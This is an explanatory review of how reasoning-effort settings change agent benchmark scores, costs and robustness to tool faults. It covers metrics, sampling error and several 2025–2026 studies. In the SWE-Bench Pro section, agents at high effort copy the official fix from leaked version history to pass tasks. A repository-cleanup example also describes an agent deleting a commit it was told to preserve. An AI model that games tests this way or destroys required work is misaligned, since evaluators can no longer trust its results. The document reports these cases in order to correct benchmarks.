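# Reasoning effort in agent evaluations and its effect on robustness to environmental stress

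## Reasoning effort, environmental stress and how their interaction is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next action. The tools may query a database, run code, click on a web page or book a flight. Many current models can also write working text before each action, and developers can set how much they write. This setting, called reasoning effort, affects how well agents score on tests.

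Most of those tests take place in stable environments, where every tool works and every field keeps its name. Deployed agents encounter services that time out, updates that rename fields, incorrect prices and customers who change their request partway through. Environmental stress is any such change to tools, data, users or timing that makes a task harder to carry out but leaves it solvable. Experiments can test whether extra reasoning helps an agent cope with this stress, but the answer depends partly on what they measure.

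### Agents and the effort setting

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which an agent receives a question about a database and has 4,450 functions available. The agent writes a search query, reads the documentation of the functions it finds, writes a short plan and then writes a block of Python code that calls one of them. The harness, the program around the model, runs the code and returns the output or an error message. The cycle repeats until the agent answers or reaches the step cap, the largest number of turns the harness allows. The full record of one run is called its trajectory.

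The prompt in that benchmark asks the model to write its planning as ordinary visible output. Newer models are trained to reason, and their reasoning is hidden. OpenAI's guide for developers describes "reasoning tokens" that the model generates before its visible reply and, in recent models, between tool calls. A token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which models read and write. The developer pays for the reasoning tokens but cannot read them, and each response includes a count of them. A single request may use a few hundred or tens of thousands. This count is the realized reasoning of a run, as distinct from the setting the developer chose.

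Model providers have let developers control reasoning effort in three ways. The most common now is a label. OpenAI's labels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five for its Claude models, from low to max. An older method is the thinking budget, which caps the number of reasoning tokens in one request. Anthropic deprecated it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in favour of the labels. The third is a switch that turns thinking on or off, which is no longer available on some recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the label none, and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error to any request that tries to disable thinking. Experimenters can therefore no longer make the cleanest comparison, the same model with and without reasoning, on those models.

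The amount of reasoning a model does can vary at a fixed effort setting. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and its page *Steering thinking* says that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort but always thinks at max. OpenAI's models likewise spend fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at the same setting. A fault that makes a task harder may well therefore change how much the model reasons, even if the effort setting stays the same.

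The effort label also affects more than reasoning. According to Anthropic, lower effort means fewer and terser tool calls, and in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. A finding that high effort helps an agent cope with a broken tool therefore doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the extra tool calls may have caused it.

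### Kinds of environmental stress

Wang and colleagues separate internal errors, which the agent causes (for example, by passing a wrong argument), from external errors, which it cannot control. Environmental stress produces external errors, and its several kinds make quite different demands on reasoning.

With an explicit fault, the tool returns an error message, such as a timeout, a refused connection or a rate-limit error. The agent does not have to detect the failure itself, and often it only needs to call the tool again. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) classifies faults by whether a retry can fix them. Retrying can resolve a timeout or a temporary rate limit, but if an account is suspended, the agent needs another way to reach the goal.

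In a silent fault, the tool returns something plausible but wrong without warning, such as an old value from a cache, and the agent has to notice that it conflicts with the information it already has. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Sun and others (2024) in which language models often detected silent tool errors but failed to recover from them, so one bad value caused errors in later steps.

Some environmental stress comes from interfaces that still work but have changed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rename the fields in a tool's response from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", turn 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wrap the whole response in an extra layer. An agent can handle all of these changes by reading the response. In harder cases, the effect of an action changes, and the agent has to infer the new rule from its own failed attempts.

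Users also add noise when they mistype, abbreviate, mention irrelevant details and correct themselves. Rabanser and colleagues imitate this by having a model rewrite each instruction as if it were typed in a hurry, while keeping all the information. Gupta adds distracting details and mid-task corrections.

Time pressure differs from the other stresses because the environment keeps changing while the model reasons, so a better decision may arrive too late. Many tests that look dynamic lack this property. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) places agents on a grid where hazards spread, the "weather" shifts every 25 steps and the agent's own moves become less reliable after 100. But the game is turn-based and counts only actions against the agent, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Conversely, an ordinary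 harness may impose time pressure unintentionally. Rabanser and colleagues allow five minutes per task on one of their benchmarks and ten on the other, and a slow, thorough agent is more likely to run out of time.

### Why a stressed task must stay solvable

If the experimenter breaks the only tool that can finish a task, the score falls to zero at every level of effort, and the drop measures only how many tasks the experimenter broke. The model should then stop and report that the task cannot be finished, instead of looking for another way to finish it. Wang and colleagues test this separately by disabling every solution. Models differ markedly on this test, and some continue until they run out of turns.

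Their main test is designed so that every run meets a fault but can still succeed. Each of its 830 questions can be answered either with one function that does the whole job or with a combination of smaller ones. The two routes share no functions, so when the harness disables the first function the agent calls, the other route stays open. Rabanser and colleagues get a similar guarantee for renamed parameters by translating the new names back before the call reaches the underlying system.

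Another way is to have people do the stressed tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had computer science graduate students work under every condition in *StressWeb*, a benchmark of web agents, and the students scored 100% throughout. When clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time, the students' average number of steps rose from 7.0 to 10.3, about what one would expect if they simply retried each failed action.

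The grid game's episodes are less certain to be solvable. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe them as solvable, but by default the map holds only two of the three keys required to exit. The third has to come from a tile whose contents depend partly on chance, so an agent could fail through bad luck.

### How benchmarks apply stress

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a model's accuracy under stress divided by its accuracy on the same tasks without stress, with the ratio capped at 1. Fault robustness uses injected tool faults, environment robustness uses changed formats and parameter names, and prompt robustness uses reworded instructions. The study covers 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of research questions that require web browsing, files and code, and τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk and scores the final state of the database. Fault and environment robustness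 were near 1 for most models on τ-bench and high on GAIA, while prompt robustness varied considerably. The researchers find this counterintuitive because models seem to handle technical failures well but struggle with rephrased requests.

The high retention under faults is weak evidence that models recover well, because few faults reach the agent. The nominal fault rate is 20% of tool calls, but in the study's pseudocode the wrapper around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would therefore see a fault in roughly one run out of five.

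Gupta varies three things together: the number of repeated runs that must all succeed (k), how much the task description is reworded (ε) and the intensity of tool faults (λ). The resulting reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), can be used to test whether an agent that tolerates rewording and faults separately also tolerates them together. Success fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. The experiment is small, with 20 tasks, two runs per setting and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. An agent that alternates thoughts and actions recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, and one that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. These samples are too small to settle whether reflection affects recovery, but they don't support the idea that more reflection must improve it.

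StressWeb uses stronger disturbances. Bai and colleagues built 10 websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on each task seven times, once clean and once under each of six disturbances, with the instructions unchanged. They score the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so an agent gets credit for completing part of a task. In their summary, the models pass 46.7% to 61.4% of checkpoints in clean runs and 34.6% to 50.1% under stress. Their per-model results differ slightly. The lowest clean score is 43.0%, and the stress averages include the clean run for all models but one. Without the clean runs, the stress averages range from 33.3% to 48.2%.

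How far scores fell depended on the kind of stress. The average across models was about 54% without stress, 49.8% with clutter in the page's code, 46.1% when actions failed at random and 43.0% with pop-up windows. Scores fell most when the rules changed so that certain buttons required a double click. Models passed 31.3% of checkpoints when the page announced this change and 26.2% when it did not. The harness's cap of 100 steps explains some of the loss. GPT-5.2 used 95.7 steps on average in the unannounced version, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the cap.

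None of these studies was designed to vary reasoning effort, which limits what can be concluded from their comparisons between models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran four models at their default thinking budgets, medium or high, and a fifth, Qwen3, with no thinking. Qwen3 won 2% of games on the smallest grid and none on the larger ones. They take this as a sign that the game needs strong reasoning and adaptation, which may be true, but Qwen3 also differs from the others in developer, size and training. Rabanser and colleagues report that reasoning models are generally more reliable than non-reasoning ones, but only one of their 15 models, GPT-5.2, appears in both groups, once as standard and once at medium effort. The rest of the comparison is between different models.

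### Two questions and four measures

The claim that reasoning makes agents more robust can mean that an agent scores higher under stress when it uses more effort, or that stress lowers its score less than it would with less effort. A company choosing an effort setting for a system that already runs on unreliable tools needs to know whether the score under stress is higher. A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning helps specifically against faults, beyond making the agent better at everything, needs to know whether stress lowers the score less. Statisticians call this second effect an interaction, because the effect of stress on the score depends on the effort.

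To ask about the score under stress, one compares two numbers. The loss takes four, a clean and a stressed score at each of two effort levels, and there is more than one way to combine them. Write C for the clean score and S for the stressed score, both as fractions between 0 and 1:

- Absolute drop = C − S
- Retention = S / C
- Odds ratio = [S / (1 − S)] / [C / (1 − C)]
- Difference in differences = (C − S at high effort) − (C − S at low effort)

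The absolute drop is the number of percentage points by which stress lowers the success rate. Retention, which Rabanser and colleagues use, is the success rate under stress divided by the success rate without it. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The odds ratio divides the odds under stress by the odds without it. It equals retention divided by the factor by which failures grow, so it reflects changes in both successes and failures. Measuring an interaction with any of these three requires comparing its values at both effort levels. The difference in differences makes this comparison for the absolute drop by subtracting the drop at low effort from the drop at high effort. Zero means that stress lowers success by the same number of points at both levels, and a positive value means that it lowers success more at high effort.

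Take an invented example. The numbers below come from no experiment.

| Invented agent | Clean | Stressed | Absolute drop | Retention | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% | 0.38 |
| High effort | 80% | 55% | 25 points | 69% | 0.31 |

High effort gives the better score under stress, 55% against 20%. Whether it makes the agent more robust depends on how the drop from the unstressed score is measured. The high-effort agent falls from 80% to 55% and the low-effort agent from 40% to 20%. High effort therefore loses more percentage points (25 against 20, a difference in differences of 5) but keeps a larger share of its unstressed score (69% against 50%). Its odds of success fall more, because its failure rate more than doubles, from 20% to 45%, while the low-effort agent's rises only from 60% to 80%.

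If effort made no difference to the damage, the high-effort agent's expected score under stress would depend on the measure. An equal drop in points would take it from 80% to 60%, as would an equal odds ratio with these particular numbers, while equal retention would take it to 40%. The invented result of 55% therefore makes the high-effort agent look less robust by points lost and by odds ratio, but more robust by retention. Real experiments that switch thinking on and off have also produced disagreements of this kind.

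No measure is correct for every purpose. Percentage points suit someone who pays for each failed booking. Retention allows comparison between agents of unequal ability, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it, though they acknowledge that the choice is subjective. However, it can make a strong agent look robust even when its failures have multiplied. Odds treat success and failure alike and behave better near 0% and 100%, but few readers find them intuitive. If a study reports all four scores, readers can compute any of these measures, but if it reports only retention, they can't compute the others.

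### Floors, ceilings and chance

An agent that scores 2% on clean tasks can lose at most 2 points, however fragile it is, which is a floor effect. At 0%, its retention is undefined. A ceiling effect occurs when the clean score is near 100% and the stress is mild, because every setting stays near 100% and extra effort has no room to show a benefit. Rabanser and colleagues report a ceiling effect for fault and environment robustness, and Gupta's agents are close to one, scoring 96.9% before any rewording.

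Floors and ceilings can also distort results in a less obvious way. If stress always multiplied the odds of success by 0.375 (the unrounded ratio for low effort in the invented example), an agent at 98% would fall to about 95%, one at 80% to 60%, and one at 5% to about 2%. The odds ratio is the same in each case, but the drops are about 3, 20 and 3 points. Higher effort usually changes the clean score, so the drop in points can shrink or grow even when stress has the same effect on the odds. Tests with clean scores in the middle of the range at both effort levels limit this distortion.

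Chance also affects the results, since the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the sampling temperature (the setting for deliberate randomness) at zero wherever the model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Small samples add further uncertainty. Gupta names rate limits as the most damaging type of fault, with 93.75% success against 98.75% for timeouts, but each figure rests on 80 episodes, so the difference is only four episodes. With 50 games per grid size in the grid game, a success rate of 48% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some of the changes in rank that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka observe may be due to chance.

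Sampling error affects interactions most, because the errors of all four scores enter the result. With 100 independent runs for each score in the invented example, the advantage of high effort under stress is 35 points with a standard error of about 6, which is clearly distinguishable from zero. The difference in differences is 5 points with a standard error of about 9, which is not. Reducing that standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,300 runs per score. Using the same tasks in all four conditions lowers the number of runs needed, because hard tasks are then hard in every condition and part of the noise cancels. Even so, an experiment large enough to show that effort raises the score under stress can still be far too small to show that effort reduces the loss caused by stress.

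## How much the effort setting alone changes agent benchmark scores

Every robustness measure above starts from a clean score, so an experimenter needs to know how much the effort setting alone changes that score. In experiments without added stress, the changes ranged from gains of more than 20 percentage points to small losses, depending on the model, the benchmark and, in one case, whether the agent could look up the answer.

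### Whether higher effort raises the score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They ran four of the models at two effort levels, which gives 36 comparisons with the same model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy at the higher effort level was equal or lower in 21 comparisons and higher in 15. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, because the 21 include ties.

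A count of 21 in 36 is close to what chance would produce. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, scores would fall in 18 comparisons on average, and in 21 or more about one time in five. Ties raise the expected count further. The comparisons also overlap, since the same model often attempts the same tasks in two harnesses. The count is therefore weak evidence that effort harms agents in general, but it suggests that higher effort did not reliably improve these models' scores.

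The choice of models also limits what we can conclude from the count. Twelve comparisons are between low and high effort in OpenAI's o4-mini. The other 24 are between no reasoning and "high" effort in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. For Claude, "high" meant a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, the default in the software library that passed on the requests. Two-thirds of the comparisons therefore test 2025 models with an amount of reasoning that is now modest.

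Kapoor and colleagues did not test why higher effort so often failed to help, but they used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three of the benchmarks for recurring problems, some of which could be causes. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tell agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it was unsure it had enough. More reasoning could plausibly make that worse. On AssistantBench and on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed runs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, which extra reasoning may do nothing to remove. These figures do not separate low effort from high, so they can't show whether any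 of these problems explains the result.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at more effort levels. They ran eight models on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. They kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same at every level. They left out the max setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with one run per task at each level.

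| Model | None | Lowest reasoning level | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 (low) | 70.8 (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 (low) | 74.2 (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 (low) | 82.0 (xhigh) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 (low) | 75.3 (xhigh) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 (low) | 69.7 (max) |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 (low) | 37.1 (max) |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 (high) | 71.9 (max) |
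| Kimi K3 | not available | 77.5 (low) | 73.0 (max) |

Between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, six models improve, GLM-5.2 stays level and Kimi K3 gets worse. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±8 to 10 points. The gains of Luna (21 points) and Sonnet 5 (18 points) exceed that margin, but Kimi K3's loss is only four tasks.

More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Inkling all solve more tasks with reasoning off (the "none" column) than at low effort, and Sonnet 5 does as well with reasoning off as at xhigh. The settings may partly explain Sonnet 5's results. Sun and colleagues describe setting its effort level only when thinking was on, so at low effort the model had a signal to use fewer actions as well as less reasoning, but with thinking off it apparently had no such signal. Switching thinking on and off can therefore give different results from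 moving between low and high effort, even with the same model and tasks.

Terminal-Bench also limits the time for each task, which puts slow, high-effort runs at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues extended the limits three- to ninefold for the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but kept the standard limits for the other models.

### Effort and the ranking of models

A model that gains a lot from higher effort can overtake others that gain little. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at three effort levels on 161 office tasks, ranging from single-service queries to workflows across several systems. Each model attempted every task three times and passed it only if all three attempts scored at least 0.75 out of 1. These runs had no injected faults.

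| Model and measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: tasks passed | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4: output tokens per run | 2,381 | 3,631 | 5,518 |
| GPT-5.4: tool calls per run | 12.5 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks passed | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: output tokens per run | 1,659 | 2,014 | 4,342 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: tool calls per run | 5.9 | 6.2 | 11.6 |

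Gemini gains 23.6 points from low to high effort, nearly all of it between medium and high. GPT-5.4 gains 2.4 points over the same range and scores highest at medium, but the difference between 99 tasks at medium and 97 at high is too small to show that high effort hurts the model.

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini at all three effort levels, but its lead is 27.3 points at medium, where it passes almost twice as many tasks, and 4.3 points at high. Ye and colleagues ran all 14 models in their main comparison at the highest effort each one offers, and Gemini came seventh on these tasks. With its medium or low score instead, and the other models' scores unchanged, Gemini would have come thirteenth, ahead of only Nemotron 3 Super. GPT-5.4 would have stayed third with its medium score and tied for third with its low one. Comparisons of two models under stress have the same weakness, because one model may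 be running at an effort level that suits it badly.

The strict pass rule somewhat exaggerates the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that every task were equally hard and the three attempts were independent. A model that succeeded on 69% of single attempts would pass all three on 33% of tasks, and one that succeeded on 82% would pass all three on 55%, so a 13-point rise in single-attempt success would become a 22-point rise under the strict rule. Ye and colleagues report the effort comparison only under that rule, so Gemini's gain may come largely from succeeding more consistently on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

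Gemini's score also jumps between medium and high effort, where its tool calls almost double. It may have been stopping too soon at the lower levels, in which case the extra actions could account for much of the improvement.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison between reasoning more and acting more. Agents in this benchmark judge whether another agent's run succeeded, and they may use tools to inspect the result. They are scored by F1, which rewards finding true successes and penalises accepting failures. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 77.3 without thinking and 77.1 with it. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 1.7 for GPT-5-mini at low effort and 1.4 for DeepSeek without thinking, so most of these differences are small relative to the noise. However, DeepSeek V3.2's scores rose in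 every subdomain Shi and colleagues tried when they raised the cap on turns, especially where the cap had been tight.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

A total score doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. Sun and colleagues find that the sets of tasks solved at low and high effort are often not nested, meaning that an agent can fail tasks at high effort that it solved at low effort. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest.

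A model can also get some questions wrong that it previously got right, even as its total score rises. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that models answer without tools, raising Inkling from low to medium effort produced a net gain of 16 questions. However, at medium effort it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had answered correctly at least once in four attempts at low effort.

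Chance alone can make a model solve a task at low effort and fail it at high effort, so a reversal like this does not show that high effort made the model worse at that task. An agent with an even chance of solving a task will solve it on a first run and fail on a second a quarter of the time, even at the same effort setting. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task once per level, so their main results cannot distinguish chance reversals from a real effect. For Sol, 13 tasks changed outcome, eight in one direction and five in the other. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

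To check, Sun and colleagues turned to DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks whose creators had released four runs per task at each level. Five of the eight models appear there at more than one level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a task was lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Even under this stricter rule, every model lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, while GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 between high and max. GPT-5.6 Luna lost none between low and max, but it had solved only five tasks at low.

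Four runs reduce the role of chance but do not remove it. A task that an agent solves 30% of the time has a 76% chance of at least one pass in four runs and a 24% chance of none. Even if the agent's ability doesn't change, such a task will look solved at one level and unsolved at the next about 18% of the time. The 12-to-7 split for Sonnet 5 could also easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reversals persist at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that effort lowered the probability of success on any task. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a single run at high effort is not guaranteed to solve everything a run at low effort would have solved.

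The same problem affects robustness studies that track individual tasks. Repeated runs without stress, at the same effort setting, show how many tasks an agent would pass in one run and fail in another anyway.

### Longer runs and higher costs

Effort has a much clearer effect on cost than on success. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on cost using only tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix bugs and make other changes in real software projects, Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, a factor of 4.54 when calculated from unrounded costs. On DeepSWE, cost rose with every step up in effort for all five models.

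Reasoning tokens account for only part of the increase. Most harnesses resend the whole history of the run with each call, so every later call includes the cost of the early steps. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input. Sol's calls on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 14.7 to 28.4 per task, a factor of 1.9, and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a factor of 3.5. On DeepSWE, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost, and reasoning at most 15%.

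This also explains how the "none" setting can cost more than "low". On the tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna took many more small steps without reasoning, averaging 21.5 calls compared with 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off raised input spending about twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258, and made the whole run cost 4.58 times as much, even with no reasoning tokens to pay for.

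The number of steps affects robustness as well as cost, because many experiments make each tool call fail with a fixed probability, so an agent that makes more calls meets more faults. Suppose each of Luna's calls used one tool and 2% of them failed visibly. About 10% of its runs at low effort would meet a fault, against 35% with reasoning off. Luna might then lose more points with reasoning off even if it handled each fault equally well. Higher effort can also lead to more faults, since Sol's runs are longer at xhigh than at low. Experimenters can allow for this by reporting how many faults each agent met along with its final score.

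### Checking work and looking up answers

At high effort, agents use some of their extra steps to check their work. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in trajectories from 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and counted those in which an agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected. The average count rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher level, even on tasks they passed at both levels or failed at both, so much of the checking did not affect whether they passed.

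Kapoor and colleagues had found that agents which verified their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The two findings are compatible. An agent that has come close to a solution has something to verify, so verification can correlate with success even if the checks contribute little. In a clean environment, many checks only confirm a correct result. Checking could help more when a tool silently returns a wrong value, but none of these experiments tested that.

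A check also helps only if it covers what the task requires. In a Terminal-Bench task about DNA sequences, Sol's highest-effort run ended with a report that its output satisfied a numerical constraint, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that constraint. Sol's low-effort run passed. In a task about cleaning up a software repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more often at max effort but rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that the task required it to preserve. Its lower-effort run kept the commit and passed.

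High effort also made Sol much more likely to look for an existing answer. The standard SWE-Bench Pro environment contains each project's version history, which can include the official fix for the bug the agent has to repair. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task, with reasoning off, it solved the bug from the description and the code for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then found the official fix in the history, replaced its own solution with it and confirmed that the two files matched. That run cost $1.00. Both runs counted as successes.

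Sun and colleagues therefore built a corrected environment that removed the old version history and limited internet access to approved sources of software packages. They ran the same 44 tasks, a small sample of the benchmark, in both the original and corrected environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest reasoning levels.

| Model | Original, lowest to highest | Corrected, lowest to highest |
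|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 to 84.1 | 47.7 to 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 to 72.7 | 50.0 to 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 to 77.3 | 59.1 to 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 to 79.5 | 56.8 to 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 to 84.1 | 54.5 to 72.7 |
| Inkling | 18.2 to 65.9 | 25.0 to 54.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 to 70.5 | 54.5 to 43.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 to 93.2 | 54.5 to 70.5 |

In the original environment, all eight models score higher with more effort, by an average of 26 points. In the corrected environment, the average gain is 8 points, and Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 score lower at their highest effort level than at their lowest. Sol's 16-point gain disappears. It still tried to find answers online, on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked those attempts.

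With 44 tasks and one run each, the change for any single model is uncertain. The scoring also penalizes high effort, because a run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if its fix works. Still, all eight models scored lower in the corrected environment at their highest effort level, and for five the drop was statistically significant on its own.

A leak of this kind could also distort a test of robustness. If an experimenter disabled some of the tools in the original environment, an agent at xhigh could still copy the official fix from the version history and appear to have recovered from the fault.

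## What it means to hold reasoning effort fixed

In one robotics experiment, an eightfold difference in thinking budget barely changed how much the model reasoned. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, tested agents that write control programs for simulated robots. Each agent wrote a program, received a report on how the robot performed at tasks such as hanging up a wrench or inserting a USB-C plug, and revised the program over two rounds. Two of the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 5, with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request.

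The model reasoned for a median of 420 tokens per turn under the high budget and 387 under the low one, so Chen and colleagues declined to call this an effort comparison and treated the two agents as samples of one model. The low-budget agent's first programs succeeded 57% of the time and the high-budget agent's 41%, but after two rounds of feedback the low-budget agent reached 74% and the high-budget agent 81%. Because the agents reasoned for similar lengths, this reversal is not good evidence that long reasoning hurts first attempts but helps with repairs. If the two agents are samples of one model, the 16-point gap between their first programs shows how far apart the results of two batches of 25 runs can be when nothing important differs between them.

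Let W be the number of tokens the model would spend on a request if it had no cap, and B the cap. As long as the model does not adjust its reasoning to the cap itself, it produces R = min(W, B) tokens. Lowering B from 32,000 to 4,000 then changes R only on requests where W exceeds 4,000. If there are no such requests, the agents run under the two caps receive the same treatment, so any difference in their scores is due to chance and the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of effort.

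A fault may lengthen an agent's reasoning enough to reach a token cap that clean runs never reach. Suppose an agent normally reasons for 400 tokens per turn but needs 6,000 to work out why two tools disagree. A 4,000-token cap would not affect its clean runs but would cut its reasoning short after the fault. An evaluator who measured reasoning length only in clean runs would wrongly conclude that the cap never took effect.

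### Whether an effort label changes the amount of reasoning

Effort labels can fail in the same way. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort to test whether the models reason longest on the questions that take people longest, and whether effort changes that match. They used single questions, not agent tasks, of six kinds: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, inferences about order and intuitions about causes.

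Before testing the match, Hu and Wang divided the average length of reasoning at high effort by the average at low effort. For arithmetic, the ratio was about 1.0 in both models. The differences were larger on the consistency and ordering questions, but still small compared with the differences between kinds of task. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort parameter sets an upper limit and that training determines how much the model reasons below it. Their data fit that account, but many of the questions were easy, and the models may have had nothing more to work out.

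Sun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the eight models they tested, describing effort as more like a fixed multiplier on computation than an upper limit. Even on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, its average cost was up to 42 times higher at high effort than at its lowest level. Both findings may be right, since the models differ and Sun and colleagues used harder tasks, including competition mathematics and long coding jobs. Neither finding can be used to predict how an effort label will affect another model in another harness, so each experiment has to measure the effect.

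Even when the effort setting works, it can't show a benefit on tasks the model has already mastered. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which coding agents revive software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from public specifications. They ran Opus 5 at five effort levels on two of the writing tasks, the cores of a business accounting system and a drafting program. They first inspected the outgoing requests to confirm that the setting reached the provider and that each level produced a different request.

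The effort setting changed the agent's behaviour. On the accounting task, Opus 5 took 9 turns and 204 seconds at low effort and 31 turns and 1,464 seconds at max, and the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79. At every effort level, it scored 5 out of 5 on this task and 31 out of 31 on the drafting task. The model already had full marks at its default setting, so Liu and colleagues do not conclude that effort is useless.

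Liu and colleagues picked the drafting task because its score of 29 out of 31 seemed to leave room for improvement. The same two operations then failed at all five effort levels, so they rechecked their grading program and found two errors in it. A failure that persists at every effort level may therefore be caused by an error in the test.

### What an evaluator can hold equal

Within one model, an evaluator can change the effort setting and check how much the reasoning changed. Two models have no common unit of effort, so an evaluator comparing them has to choose what to equalize, and will be answering a different question depending on that choice.

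Running both models at the same effort label, such as "xhigh", shows what a developer would get by choosing that setting for each, but it does not equalize how much they reason. In the robotics study, GPT-6 Sol at xhigh used a median of 5,100 thinking tokens per session to write its first program, while an Opus 5 agent that ran at xhigh in at least 64% of its sessions used 30,800. The two counts come from different programs and may not be strictly comparable, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. A model may therefore look fragile only because it reasons less than the other at the same label.

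Matching realized reasoning would show which model does more with the same amount. Developers can set a label or a cap but not an exact amount, so an evaluator has to run each model at several levels and compare results at similar token counts. Even then, tokens from different models are not equivalent. Across the ten robotics agents, thinking per revision round barely correlated with improvement (a rank correlation of 0.09). DeepSeek V4 used 69,200 tokens per round and gained 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol used 3,200 and gained 20, though all of Sol's gain came from the USB-C task. Matching reasoning tokens also ignores the extra steps that some models take when they reason less.

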